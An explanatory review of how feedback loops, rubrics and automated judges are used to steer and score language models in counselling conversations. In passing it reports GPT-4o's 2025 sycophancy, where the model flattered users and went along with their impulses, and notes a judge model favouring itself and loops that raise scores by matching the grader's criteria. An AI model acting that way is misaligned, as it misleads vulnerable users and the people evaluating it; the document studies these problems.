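# Prompting and feedback loops for steering language models in counselling-style dialogue

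## What a feedback cycle is and what counsellors regard as good practice

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People bring personal troubles to such assistants. On the platform Character.AI, a persona named Therapist had held more than 40 million conversations by the time Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues described it in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. Clinicians and developers have therefore tried to make models answer more as a good counsellor would. They commonly instruct the model, read its reply, tell it what was wrong and let it try again. One round of reply, assessment, correction and new reply is a feedback cycle. A counselling model is a language model instructed or trained to reply as a counsellor or supporter would, but the name does not imply any qualification.

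Prompting has a practical advantage over training. Psychotherapy transcripts are private, so models have probably seen few of them. For that reason, Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) thought in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* that careful prompting might be the most suitable way to shape a model for this work.

### How a model arrives at a reply

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict each word from the words before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how likely each word is to come next. A model at this stage is poor at answering questions or following instructions, as Anthropic's *Glossary* explains, so developers train it further. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank two or more replies and training makes replies like the higher-ranked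 ones more likely. Developers often train a reward model on these rankings to score replies during this process.

After release, a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its context changes from one turn to the next. The context is all the text the model reads before writing its next reply, including the conversation so far and any feedback. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the application sends this whole text again at every turn. A counselling model can refer to something the client mentioned ten minutes ago because the client's words are still in that text. Product features called memory work similarly. The model writes a note during one conversation, and the application inserts it at the start of the next.

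Most products also put standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the conversation, and the model reads them at every turn. In Claude's own apps, the system prompt supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that changes to it do not reach developers who build on the model through its programming interface, so the same model can behave differently in two products. Users can often add their own standing text, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls custom instructions. A client's wishes may then conflict with the service's rules, and OpenAI trains its models to follow a chain of command covering instructions from the company, developers and users.

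### The cycle, and where a correction can sit

A feedback cycle begins when someone writes an instruction, which may be only a sentence asking the model to act as a supportive counsellor. The model then replies to a client or to a simulated client, which is a second language model or a replayed transcript standing in for a person seeking help. A clinician, the client or an automated judge (a language model that scores replies against written criteria) assesses the reply. A person or an automated supervisor (a language model that reads the replies and drafts corrections) then turns the assessor's criticism into a correction the model can use. Finally, the model replies again, either to the same message, which allows a direct comparison, or to the client's next message. In the second case, the client's new words also change the context, so it is harder to attribute any improvement to the correction.

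In an invented example of a feedback cycle, a woman who gave up alcohol some months ago writes to a counselling model, "I've started drinking again. I haven't told anyone." The model replies with a line of sympathy and five tips: pour away the alcohol in the house, avoid the friends she drinks with, keep a diary, ring a helpline, and find a meeting. A supervisor writes, "Reflect what she has told you first, then ask one open question. No tips yet." (A reflection restates what the client said or meant, and an open question can't be answered with yes or no.) The model then replies, "You've been carrying this alone, and today you decided to tell someone. What has been happening since you started again?"

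The supervisor's correction can sit in any of three places, and the choice decides how long it lasts and who feels it.

| Place | Form the correction takes in the example | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The supervisor's note, added after the first reply | Until the conversation ends, or until the note drops out of the context | This client |
| The system prompt | A rule: "When a client reports a setback, reflect and ask one open question before offering advice" | Until someone edits the prompt | Every client of that service |
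| The weights | The two replies as a pair, with the second marked as better, used in training with many other pairs | As long as that version of the model stays in use | Everyone who uses that version, in any product |

A note in the conversation is the easiest correction to make, but also the most likely to be lost. When a long chat nears the limit of what the model can read, some applications replace the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may drop details. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes other chat interfaces that drop the earliest text as new text arrives. Either process could remove the supervisor's note while the client is still writing. However, an application that keeps memory notes could carry it into the same client's next conversation.

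A rule in the system prompt lasts longer, but whoever writes it has to generalise from one case. The rule in the table will also apply to a man who writes that he has relapsed, that his hands have been shaking since he stopped yesterday, and that he needs to know where to go, even though he needs that information first.

In training, the model generalises from the supervisor's feedback without anyone writing down the rule. The supervisor's sentence disappears, leaving only a shift in the probability of certain replies. One training pair would hardly change these probabilities, but with enough pairs the model may more readily reflect what users say back to them, regardless of the system prompt, even when they only wanted a recipe.

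OpenAI had to use two of these places within days of each other in April 2025. It had released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulses. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thinks probably contributed. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm quickly, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change could mitigate the fault, but OpenAI replaced the model to remove it because the fault lay in the weights.

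### What counsellors count as good practice

The supervisor in the example was asking for motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style that uses questions and reflections to draw out a person's own reasons for change. According to the summary in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), reflective listening and open questions are consistent with MI, while confrontation and unsolicited advice are inconsistent with it and may provoke resistance.

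Trainers and researchers use fidelity scales, rather than a general impression, to judge whether a counsellor is doing this. These scales measure how closely the counsellor follows the method. The scale for MI is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI. It is used to train clinicians and to check quality in clinical trials, according to *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* from CASAA, an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico. A coder normally takes a random 20-minute stretch of a session, counts particular behaviours and gives four overall scores, each from 1 to 5.

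*Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) lists three behaviours as adherent to MI: affirming a client's specific strength or effort, seeking collaboration, and emphasising the client's autonomy. It lists two as non-adherent, Confront and Persuade. Persuade includes open argument for change, as well as tips and solutions given without an explicit statement or strong cue that the client is free to decide. The five tips in the example would almost certainly count as Persuade. The manual does allow advice. If the model had first asked whether the woman would like to hear what has helped other people, and she had agreed, a coder would have recorded the same tips as Persuade with Permission, which does not count against the counsellor.

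The model's second reply would count as a question and a reflection, probably a "complex" one, since it adds meaning to her words. However, Moyers and colleagues count open and closed questions together, so half of what the supervisor asked for would not appear in the counts and could affect only the overall scores.

Those scores show that MI has a direction, which "reflect first" leaves out. Two of the four concern change talk, the client's own language in favour of changing, and sustain talk, her language in favour of staying as she is. The other two are partnership and empathy. A counsellor should encourage change talk and avoid lingering on sustain talk. A model could follow the supervisor's instruction by telling the woman that drinking is the one thing that takes the edge off her evenings, and continue with similar reflections for half an hour. It would be credited for the reflections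 but lose marks for direction. The coder also has to know beforehand what change the session is aiming at, and the woman in the example has not yet said that she wants to stop. Moyers and colleagues consider the MITI of limited value where the counsellor does not wish to steer towards any particular goal.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured therapy that examines and tests the thoughts behind distress and changes related behaviour. In response to her message, a CBT therapist might instead agree with her to spend the session on the first evening she drank, ask what went through her mind beforehand, examine the evidence for that thought with her, and choose something together to try before they next meet. The most widely used observer-rated measure of fidelity to CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote in 1980. It has eleven items,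 each scored from 0 to 6. Six items cover general skills such as setting an agenda, understanding and collaboration, and five cover strategy and technique, including homework.

Both MI and CBT discourage lecturing. On the item for guided discovery, the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) gives 0 to a therapist who relies mainly on debate, persuasion or lecturing, and 6 to one who is especially adept at helping patients draw their own conclusions. The two approaches differ more on structure. CBT therapists set tasks, so a counselling model that never suggested anything would score 0 for homework. A correction that improves fidelity to MI can therefore lower fidelity to CBT, and a supervisor who asks only for "better counselling" hasn't specified which approach the model should follow.

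Later versions of the CBT scale differ in how they score conduct. Blackburn, James and colleagues (2001), in *Cognitive Therapy Scale*, rate each item from 0 (no adherence) to 6 (adherence with very high skill), so a single score reflects both adherence and skill. Miller (2022), working for the Beck Institute, breaks items into yes-or-no questions for a rater, which would also be easier to give to an automated judge. Experts do not always agree on the scores.

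A high fidelity score also does not prove that the client got better. Raters using the Beck Institute scale are to judge the therapist's strategy for change regardless of whether change occurred, and Moyers and colleagues ask coders not to penalise a clinician whose client offers no change talk. This is fair to counsellors, who do not control their clients. But for a counselling model, it means a feedback cycle can raise every score without showing whether it helped the person.

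Professional codes add duties that neither scale was designed to check. Iftikhar and colleagues draw on the code of the American Psychological Association, which requires psychologists to work within their competence or make a referral, base their judgements on scientific and professional knowledge, and prevent exploitative relationships. The code's first general principle is to do good and avoid harm. Accreditation standards for counsellor training in the United States also require counsellors to be able to identify addictions and co-occurring conditions, assess and respond to suicide risk, and report signs of abuse and neglect. State licensing rules make such standards legally binding on human practitioners, but counselling models have not faced the same scrutiny.

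In the drinking example, these duties matter more than the style of the reply. The second reply is better MI than the first, but only the first mentioned a helpline, and nobody has yet asked how much the woman is drinking or whether she is safe. A supervisor who corrects only style could train out the mention of a helpline.

### Why general assistants start elsewhere

The list of tips is to be expected from an assistant trained to be helpful in its next reply. A rater comparing two single replies sees a complete, practical answer beside a short one that ends in a question. *ArCHer* (2024), a paper on training models over many turns, contrasts its method with single-turn training, which produces a model that tries to settle the request at once and so packs in as much information as possible. Researchers have also measured the excess advice in experiments that rewrite the system prompt.

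*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) states the problem formally. Each reply *j* in a conversation of *K* replies earns a score *r<sub>j</sub>*, and the whole conversation earns a score *R\** for how well it served the user's goal. Training on single replies raises each *r<sub>j</sub>*, but a high total *r<sub>1</sub>* + … + *r<sub>K</sub>* does not guarantee a high *R\**, because a question that looks unhelpful at turn two may make turn six useful. *CollabLLM* therefore scores each reply by the average *R\** of simulated conversations that continue from it, and trains the model on that score.

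They tested this on document editing, coding and mathematics, with a language model playing the user. In document editing, an automated judge gave the untrained model 46 out of 100 for interactivity. Instructing it to ask clarifying questions raised the score to 62, and the best trained version scored 92. The instructed model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, and a system prompt that says "always ask an open question" could cause the same problem. None of these tasks is counselling, though, and a user who wants an article finished has a clearer goal than one who has just admitted to drinking again.

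The time scales also differ. Wu and colleagues looked at most three turns ahead when they compared reward designs. OpenAI said of the GPT-4o episode that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Counselling aims at change over weeks. A CBT therapist, for example, sets homework for the coming week and reviews it at the start of the next session. One client in the MITI manual still cannot control his blood sugar after classes, videos and home visits from a nurse. He tells the interviewer that he has been given plenty of advice on how to improve but doesn't follow it.

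## How conduct is scored, and whether experts agree

Every feedback cycle depends on someone judging one reply better than another. Researchers judge replies with four kinds of measure: counts of counsellor behaviours, fidelity scales, safety rubrics and users' ratings. Each leaves something out, and experts using the same measure sometimes give the same reply very different scores.

### Four yardsticks and their gaps

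The MITI's tallies of questions and reflections are behaviour counts. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) built a similar tally for language models in *What Users Cannot See*. It has nine behaviours in three groups: Soothe (comforting the user), Reframe (offering another way to see the situation) and Endorse (agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who was in the wrong). A rater marks each behaviour as present or absent, then rates the strength of those present from 1 to 4. Such counts are fairly easy to check, but they don't show whether a behaviour suited the moment. For example, endorsement may be right for someone who has been treated unfairly.

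Fidelity scales require more judgement. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) scored recorded sessions with the Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis. The scale has 60 items, and a therapist earns credit for an item either by doing it or by leaving it out for good reason. A fidelity scale is specific to one therapy, though, and a high score doesn't show that the client improved or was safe.

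Safety rubrics list what a chatbot must and must not do. VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, covers conversations in which the user may be suicidal. Its five dimensions are whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, converses supportively and keeps to the limits of an AI. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) states that the rubric measures safety, not effectiveness, so a chatbot could pass without helping anyone. The rubric also covers only the text of the conversation, so the score doesn't reflect whether a service passes worrying conversations to human staff.

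Users' ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, and they can come from the person the reply was meant to help. But they record only how a reply felt at the time. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up data in 2025 showed that such ratings can be badly misleading when used in training. A psychiatrist in one of the studies below also pointed out that reassurance may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

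### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) had six clinicians rate 151 conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time. Such a high percentage can overstate reliability, because raters will often agree by chance when most replies deserve the same mark.

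Suppose two raters label 100 replies safe or unsafe, and each calls 90 of them safe. Even if they had handed out those labels at random, they would have agreed on about 82 replies, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 90 replies, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Krippendorff's alpha also uses 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it can be used with more than two raters.

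For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = *V<sub>replies</sub>* / (*V<sub>replies</sub>* + *V<sub>raters</sub>* + *V<sub>residual</sub>*)

*V<sub>raters</sub>* is variation due to some raters being stricter than others, and *V<sub>residual</sub>* is the remaining variation. This version measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency and omits *V<sub>raters</sub>*, so it reflects only whether raters put the replies in the same order with the same spacing. If one rater gives three replies 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 3, 2 and 1, consistency is a perfect 1, but absolute agreement is 0.33.

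All these statistics can fall when the replies barely differ. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far models had progressed in recognising a user's delusion. Four of the models never left the lowest stage. Alpha was below zero for those models, although the raters agreed more about them than about any others.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree well enough for their scores to serve as training data. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented user messages on topics ranging from suicidal thoughts and delusions to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and practising together, then separately scored all 360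 replies without knowing which model wrote each one. This produced 1,080 annotations, each with eight scores from 1 to 5. Two of the scores concerned harm, and the others covered factors including empathy, active listening, practical next steps and clarity about the limits of an AI.

The pooled ICC for a single rater was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between replies. Under the usual guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor agreement. Agreement was highest for active listening, at 0.295, and lowest for boundaries and disclaimers, at 0.087.

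Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists differed most on the highest-risk topics. Scores were on average 0.598 points from their mean for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations was 0.602, slightly higher than for suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, though it is only about 0.14 points.

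Some raters also scored consistently higher than others. Rater A averaged 4.19 across all factors, Rater B 3.76 and Rater C 3.64. On boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

Interviews after the rating suggested why the raters disagreed. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and was fairly content with a reply that avoided it. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by making them close the chat. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a model cannot see, and gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply openly said it came from an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied on boundaries if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

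Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are clinical philosophies that no further calibration would reconcile. The scores on boundaries partly support this conclusion, because random carelessness would not produce 332 identical scores. But if the rubric had specified whether a reply must identify itself as coming from an AI, much of that gap would probably have closed, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about the policy. The study also had only three raters, who scored each reply once, so it can't show how often a psychiatrist would have disagreed with their own earlier score. The two harm scales are inconsistent too, since 5 is described in the methods as the best score on every factor, but a high harm score is treated in the results as more harm. This makes Rater C's high harm scores hard to interpret.

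Training pipelines usually average such scores. Take two invented sets of ratings:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Reply 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three raters judge reply 2 mediocre, while one rates reply 1 dangerous and another rates it excellent. A reward model trained on the average scores would receive the same label for both replies, so it could not learn that reply 1 needed further review.

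More raters would make the average more reliable but would not remove this problem. The reliability of an average of *k* raters is *k*·ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1)·ICC). With three raters and an ICC of 0.269, that gives 0.525, the figure Jafari and colleagues report. It would take nine such psychiatrists to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability. Their average would be a dependable estimate of psychiatrists' mean rating, but it still wouldn't show the split over reply 1.

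### A safety rubric on which clinicians agreed

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, obtained a very different result with VERA-MH. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They gave each dimension one of four ratings: Best Practice, High Potential for Harm, Not Relevant, or a middle rating for conduct that fell short but was unlikely to cause harm. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

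That 0.77 is a Krippendorff's alpha, so the right comparison is with Jafari and colleagues' pooled alpha of 0.147, not their ICC. The choice of statistic therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the studies differed in almost everything else.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What raters read | One reply to one message | A conversation of up to 20 turns |
| Subject | Ten kinds of risk | Suicide risk |
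| Scoring | Eight factors, each from 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, four categories, with 30 specific items to check |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, chosen for their different backgrounds | Six clinicians employed by the rubric's maker |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after each batch of 30 conversations |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

Agreement probably depends partly on the kind of question. It is easier to agree on whether a chatbot asked about suicide than on whether its empathy deserves a 3 or a 4. Agreement also varied by question when the same people answered several kinds. The clinicians in Vowels and colleagues gave identical answers 98.2% of the time on the items for clinical judgement, but only 65.7% of the time when grading the severity of a suicide risk. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, four raters reached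 a single-rater ICC of 0.82 on the stage of recognition and 0.51 on how a model interpreted the user's experience. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) reduced safety in psychosis to seven yes-or-no questions, on which two raters reached a kappa of 0.80.

Training probably matters as well. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an earlier trial in which fifteen clinicians had little training in using the rubric, and matched ratings differed 57% of the time. In the later study, all three clinicians agreed on 75% of the ratings. Belli and colleagues credit the rubric's new structure, a sequence of narrow questions. However, the training, clinicians and conversations also changed, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

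The make-up of the panels may also explain part of the gap. Colleagues at one company may share habits that three psychiatrists picked for their differences do not. The VERA-MH ratings were also well spread, with no category receiving more than about a third of them, and this can raise an agreement statistic. Neither study had the same clinicians score the same replies under both kinds of rubric, which would show how much each factor contributes.

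Jafari and colleagues would object that long calibration makes raters conform rather than judge independently. That is a fair worry if the aim is to discover what clinicians believe, but it matters less when checking whether a chatbot follows a rule that clinicians have already adopted, because the raters are then supposed to apply the same rule. Their agreement of 0.77 shows that they could do so, but not that the rule is right.

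In the most common kind of disagreement here, 27.5% of the total, one clinician chose Best Practice and another chose High Potential for Harm. The rubric makes this more likely because the most severe fault a clinician finds on a dimension decides the rating. If one clinician notices that a crisis number is missing and another overlooks it, their ratings can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

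### When a model does the scoring

Clinicians are too slow and expensive to read every reply in a large experiment, so many researchers use an automated judge and check it against clinicians on a sample. Bentley and colleagues found an alpha of 0.81 between GPT-4o's ratings and the clinicians' consensus, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. But the judges detected only 77% to 85% of the cases where the consensus was High Potential for Harm. Each judge was also very consistent when it rated the same conversations five times, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, so running it again would recover few of the harms it had missed.

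Agreement varies with what the judge scores. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges with three human experts on replies to 1,000 conversations, each answered by nine models and one human.

| Attribute | Consistency with experts (ICC, range over four judges) | Judge's average minus experts' average, on a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
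| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges were almost always lenient, most of all on empathy. The figures for safety are low partly because the experts' averages for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference to rank. Badawi and colleagues calculated these ICCs from each model's average over the whole set of conversations. Averaging removes most of the noise in single scores, so the figures cannot be compared with Jafari and colleagues' ICC. A judge that ranks nine models well may still judge a single reply unreliably, and feedback cycles usually depend on judging single replies.

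A judge's strictness matters whenever a feedback loop has a pass mark. In the therapy evaluation of *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), three judges all ranked the same model highest, but their average scores were 0.67, 0.77 and 0.86. With a pass mark of 0.80, two of the judges would send the typical reply back for correction and the third would pass it.

Researchers sometimes report that a judge agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agree with one another. In Vowels and colleagues, the judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. This comparison favours the judge because a consensus evens out individual errors, and because the team measured agreement on the same transcripts it used to calibrate the judge. *PsychAgent* (2026) instead compared a judge with two individual raters of counselling sessions. The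 weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.675 between the two raters, 0.770 between the judge and the first rater, and 0.877 between the judge and the second. The higher agreement with the second rater may simply reflect similar scoring preferences.

Fewer studies check for bias than for agreement. Of the 49 healthcare studies covered by *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), only 13 tested the LLM judge for any bias, and one looked at race, gender or socioeconomic status.

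Pillai and colleagues tested automated scoring on recordings of human therapists treating people with psychosis and other serious mental illness. Two expert supervisors scored the same ten sessions and agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The team chose a small model that can run on a clinic's own computers, and its kappa against the experts was 0.46. It did best when it had to find the relevant passages before scoring and when it handled six related items at a time instead of all 60. In a separate trial, it also scored CBT sessions higher than supportive conversations, and the difference was significant on four of five skills. This is good evidence that its scores reflect real differences between sessions, but its agreement with the experts is too low for it to replace a supervisor.

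The same model then acted as an automated supervisor for the human therapist, writing one sentence of praise and a suggestion for each of the three weakest skills. Three mental health experts compared two versions of this feedback, one of which drew on the therapy manual. They barely agreed on which was more actionable (mean kappa 0.15) and not at all on which was clearer (−0.02). Yet when they scored the feedback from 1 to 5, both versions averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 for actionability, clarity and usefulness. Pillai and colleagues plausibly infer that both versions were good. Developers who ask experts to choose between two competent corrections may therefore get little more than noise.

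### How MindEval scores a conversation

Several later experiments use MindEval, a benchmark that Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), in *MindEval*, designed with clinical psychologists. It uses three language models. One plays a patient from a detailed profile, with a four-paragraph life story that leads up to the reason for seeking help. The counselling model under test talks with this simulated client, normally for 20 turns counting both sides. An automated judge then reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 6 on five axes:

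- clinical accuracy and competence
- ethical and professional conduct
- assessment and response, meaning how well the model understands the patient and adapts
- therapeutic relationship and alliance
- AI-specific communication quality, which covers faults such as wordiness and unnatural phrasing

The final score is the mean of the five axes, averaged over all conversations. In the original test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 50 patients for each model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the conversations. All twelve models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, averaged below 4. The benchmark uses fixed patient profiles but generates new conversations each time, so a developer can't train a model on the answers.

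Four psychologists scored 60 conversations to validate the judge. Pombal and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put all the conversations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 between pairs of psychologists, and was 0.38 between the judge and the psychologists' average. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.38 means that the two rankings put about 69 of every 100 pairs of conversations in the same order. This suggests that the judge agrees with psychologists about as well as they agree with each other, which is not very well. Pombal and colleagues call the judge's correlation strong, using a standard taken from research on machine translation.

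Changing the judge altered the scores, but 86% to 91% of model pairs kept their order. GPT-5 ranked itself higher when it was the judge, however. The psychologists found that the simulated clients opened up quickly and accepted suggestions too readily, which would favour a counselling model that gives advice too soon. MindEval also leaves out imminent self-harm and other emergencies, so a higher score is not evidence that a model is safe in a crisis.

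### What lay readers miss

Developers might prefer to ask ordinary people to judge replies if experts are hard to recruit and their judgments are hard to reconcile. Chi and colleagues tested what developers would lose by doing so. They had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts as a friend, as a therapist or with no role. Compared with the replies with no role, the friend's replies endorsed the poster's view of events more often and the therapist's less often, and both were more soothing. Two raters from a professional counselling programme and 94 American adults without that training then judged samples of the replies.

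The lay raters identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters marked, even though the form included a direct question about it. They also found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend role and 2.78 for the therapist role on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer relying on preference ratings would therefore not have learned that replies in the friend role were more likely to take the user's side.

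The contrast between lay raters and experts is not clear-cut. The trained raters agreed well on soothing (a kappa of 0.80) but only modestly on endorsement (0.40), so the 30 instances are those obvious enough for both to notice. Lay raters missed a third of the reframing as well. With so few cases, the true detection rate for endorsement could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay raters were also reading replies to strangers' problems, and someone who had written the post might notice more, or might be even happier to hear that they were right.

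### What "expert-preferred" can mean

When developers say that experts preferred a model's replies, they may mean that the replies suited one expert, scored well on a panel's average, or met a written standard. The scores on boundaries show how much these can differ. A model trained on Rater C's scores would learn to remind almost every user that it is an AI and not a professional. A model trained on Rater A's scores could omit the reminder if it suggested professional help. Averaging the two gives a target of about 3, which neither psychiatrist was aiming for. A written standard would have to state whether the reminder is required, so people could see exactly what they disagreed with.

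One expert's view is coherent and quick to obtain, and it may be enough for a clinic that wants a model to follow its own lead therapist. It is misleading when a developer presents it as the profession's view. A panel's average makes more sense for qualities on which the members already agree fairly well. A written standard is the easiest of the three to test, though much of its content depends on who is chosen to write it.

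Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before rating, and keeping the scores labelled by outlook instead of merging them. The developers of a crisis line could then give most weight to clinicians whose approach suits crises. A general assistant isn't built for one kind of situation, because its next user may be in danger or may only want ideas for coping with a bad week.

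## Experiments with feedback given during the conversation

Researchers can test a correction placed in the conversation without training a model, by comparing the same kind of conversation with and without the correction. The comparison is only as reliable as the measure of improvement, and in several of these experiments that measure closely matched the instructions behind the correction.

### One model as therapist, client and expert

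Witte, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Using Llama-3 to Refine Psychotherapy in Silico*, used the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to play a therapist, a client and an expert supervisor. After each exchange, the client rated its satisfaction from 0 to 100, and the expert read the dialogue and suggested changes. The therapist then continued with the suggestions in its context and an instruction to use them to raise the client's satisfaction. The team made five runs of six exchanges each. The researchers set every client's initial rating to 30 in its prompt.

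They compared this with giving the therapist no feedback and with giving it generic comments such as "pay closer attention to the client's needs". Satisfaction rose most with the expert's feedback. The *t* statistic, a difference divided by its standard error, was 4.73 against no feedback (p = 0.002) and 4.03 against generic feedback (p = 0.004).

Differences of that size are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is unclear what the researchers counted as one observation. They report five degrees of freedom, whereas a paired comparison of five runs would have four. They also set the temperature to 0.1, which makes a model choose nearly the same words each time, so five runs show little about how the result would vary from client to client.

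In a second experiment, the researchers sampled 50 of 189 snippets from transcripts of real therapy sessions with 21 clients. A newer version of the model, Llama 3.3, played the client and rated three possible next replies: the human therapist's original reply, a new reply from the model, and the original reply as revised by the model with the expert's guidance. It rated the revised replies higher than the new ones (*t* = 4.51), and the new ones higher than the originals (*t* = 8.07).

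### Why the ratings rose

The expert and the client judged the therapist by almost the same criteria. The expert's prompt covers whether the therapist gave actionable advice, seemed to understand the client and identified goals, and the client's prompt covers whether the client got actionable advice, felt understood and has clearer goals. The therapist could therefore learn from the expert's feedback what the client was about to score. A therapist that followed this feedback would probably get a higher rating whether or not it had become a better counsellor.

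The client also saw its own previous rating each time. This happened in all three conditions, so it can't explain the gap between them, but it could widen it, because an early rise becomes the starting point for the next rating. All the ratings came from models. Witte and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add human assessments.

Ratings rose less with generic feedback than with the expert's comments, even though both added text to the context and urged the therapist to improve, over the same number of exchanges. The content of the expert's comments therefore mattered. But those comments both fitted the particular conversation and reflected the checklist, and either could explain the larger rise. Researchers could separate the two by giving the therapist the three criteria at the start and leaving out the expert. If ratings rose just as much, the expert would have added nothing beyond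 the criteria.

The transcript experiment has the same problem with the checklist, and it also lacks a condition in which the model writes fresh replies with expert guidance. Only the revised human replies used that guidance, so the client may have preferred them for the guidance or for what the human therapist had contributed. The original replies were also at a disadvantage, because a therapist in the middle of a session may have no reason to offer advice and goals in that particular sentence.

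Not every counsellor would accept the criteria, either. Witte and colleagues cite Edward Bordin's work on the alliance between therapist and client, which *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) defines as agreement on goals and tasks, and an emotional bond. A therapist can name goals and give advice without the client agreeing to either. The five tips for the woman who had started drinking again would immediately meet the criterion on actionable advice, while the reflection and open question, which are better MI, would not. A loop like this one could therefore raise satisfaction ratings while lowering fidelity to MI, and none of the experiment's measures would detect the decline.

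### Supervising with a clinical scale

Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR-SAFE*, based the feedback on the MITI instead. Their automated supervisor reads each draft reply before the client sees it. If the draft falls below a threshold on any part of the scale, the supervisor sends it back with notes on what is missing, and the counselling model revises it once. The researchers used 259 sessions between human counsellors and clients to set each threshold midway between the average for good sessions and the average for poor ones, and built their simulated clients from the same sessions.

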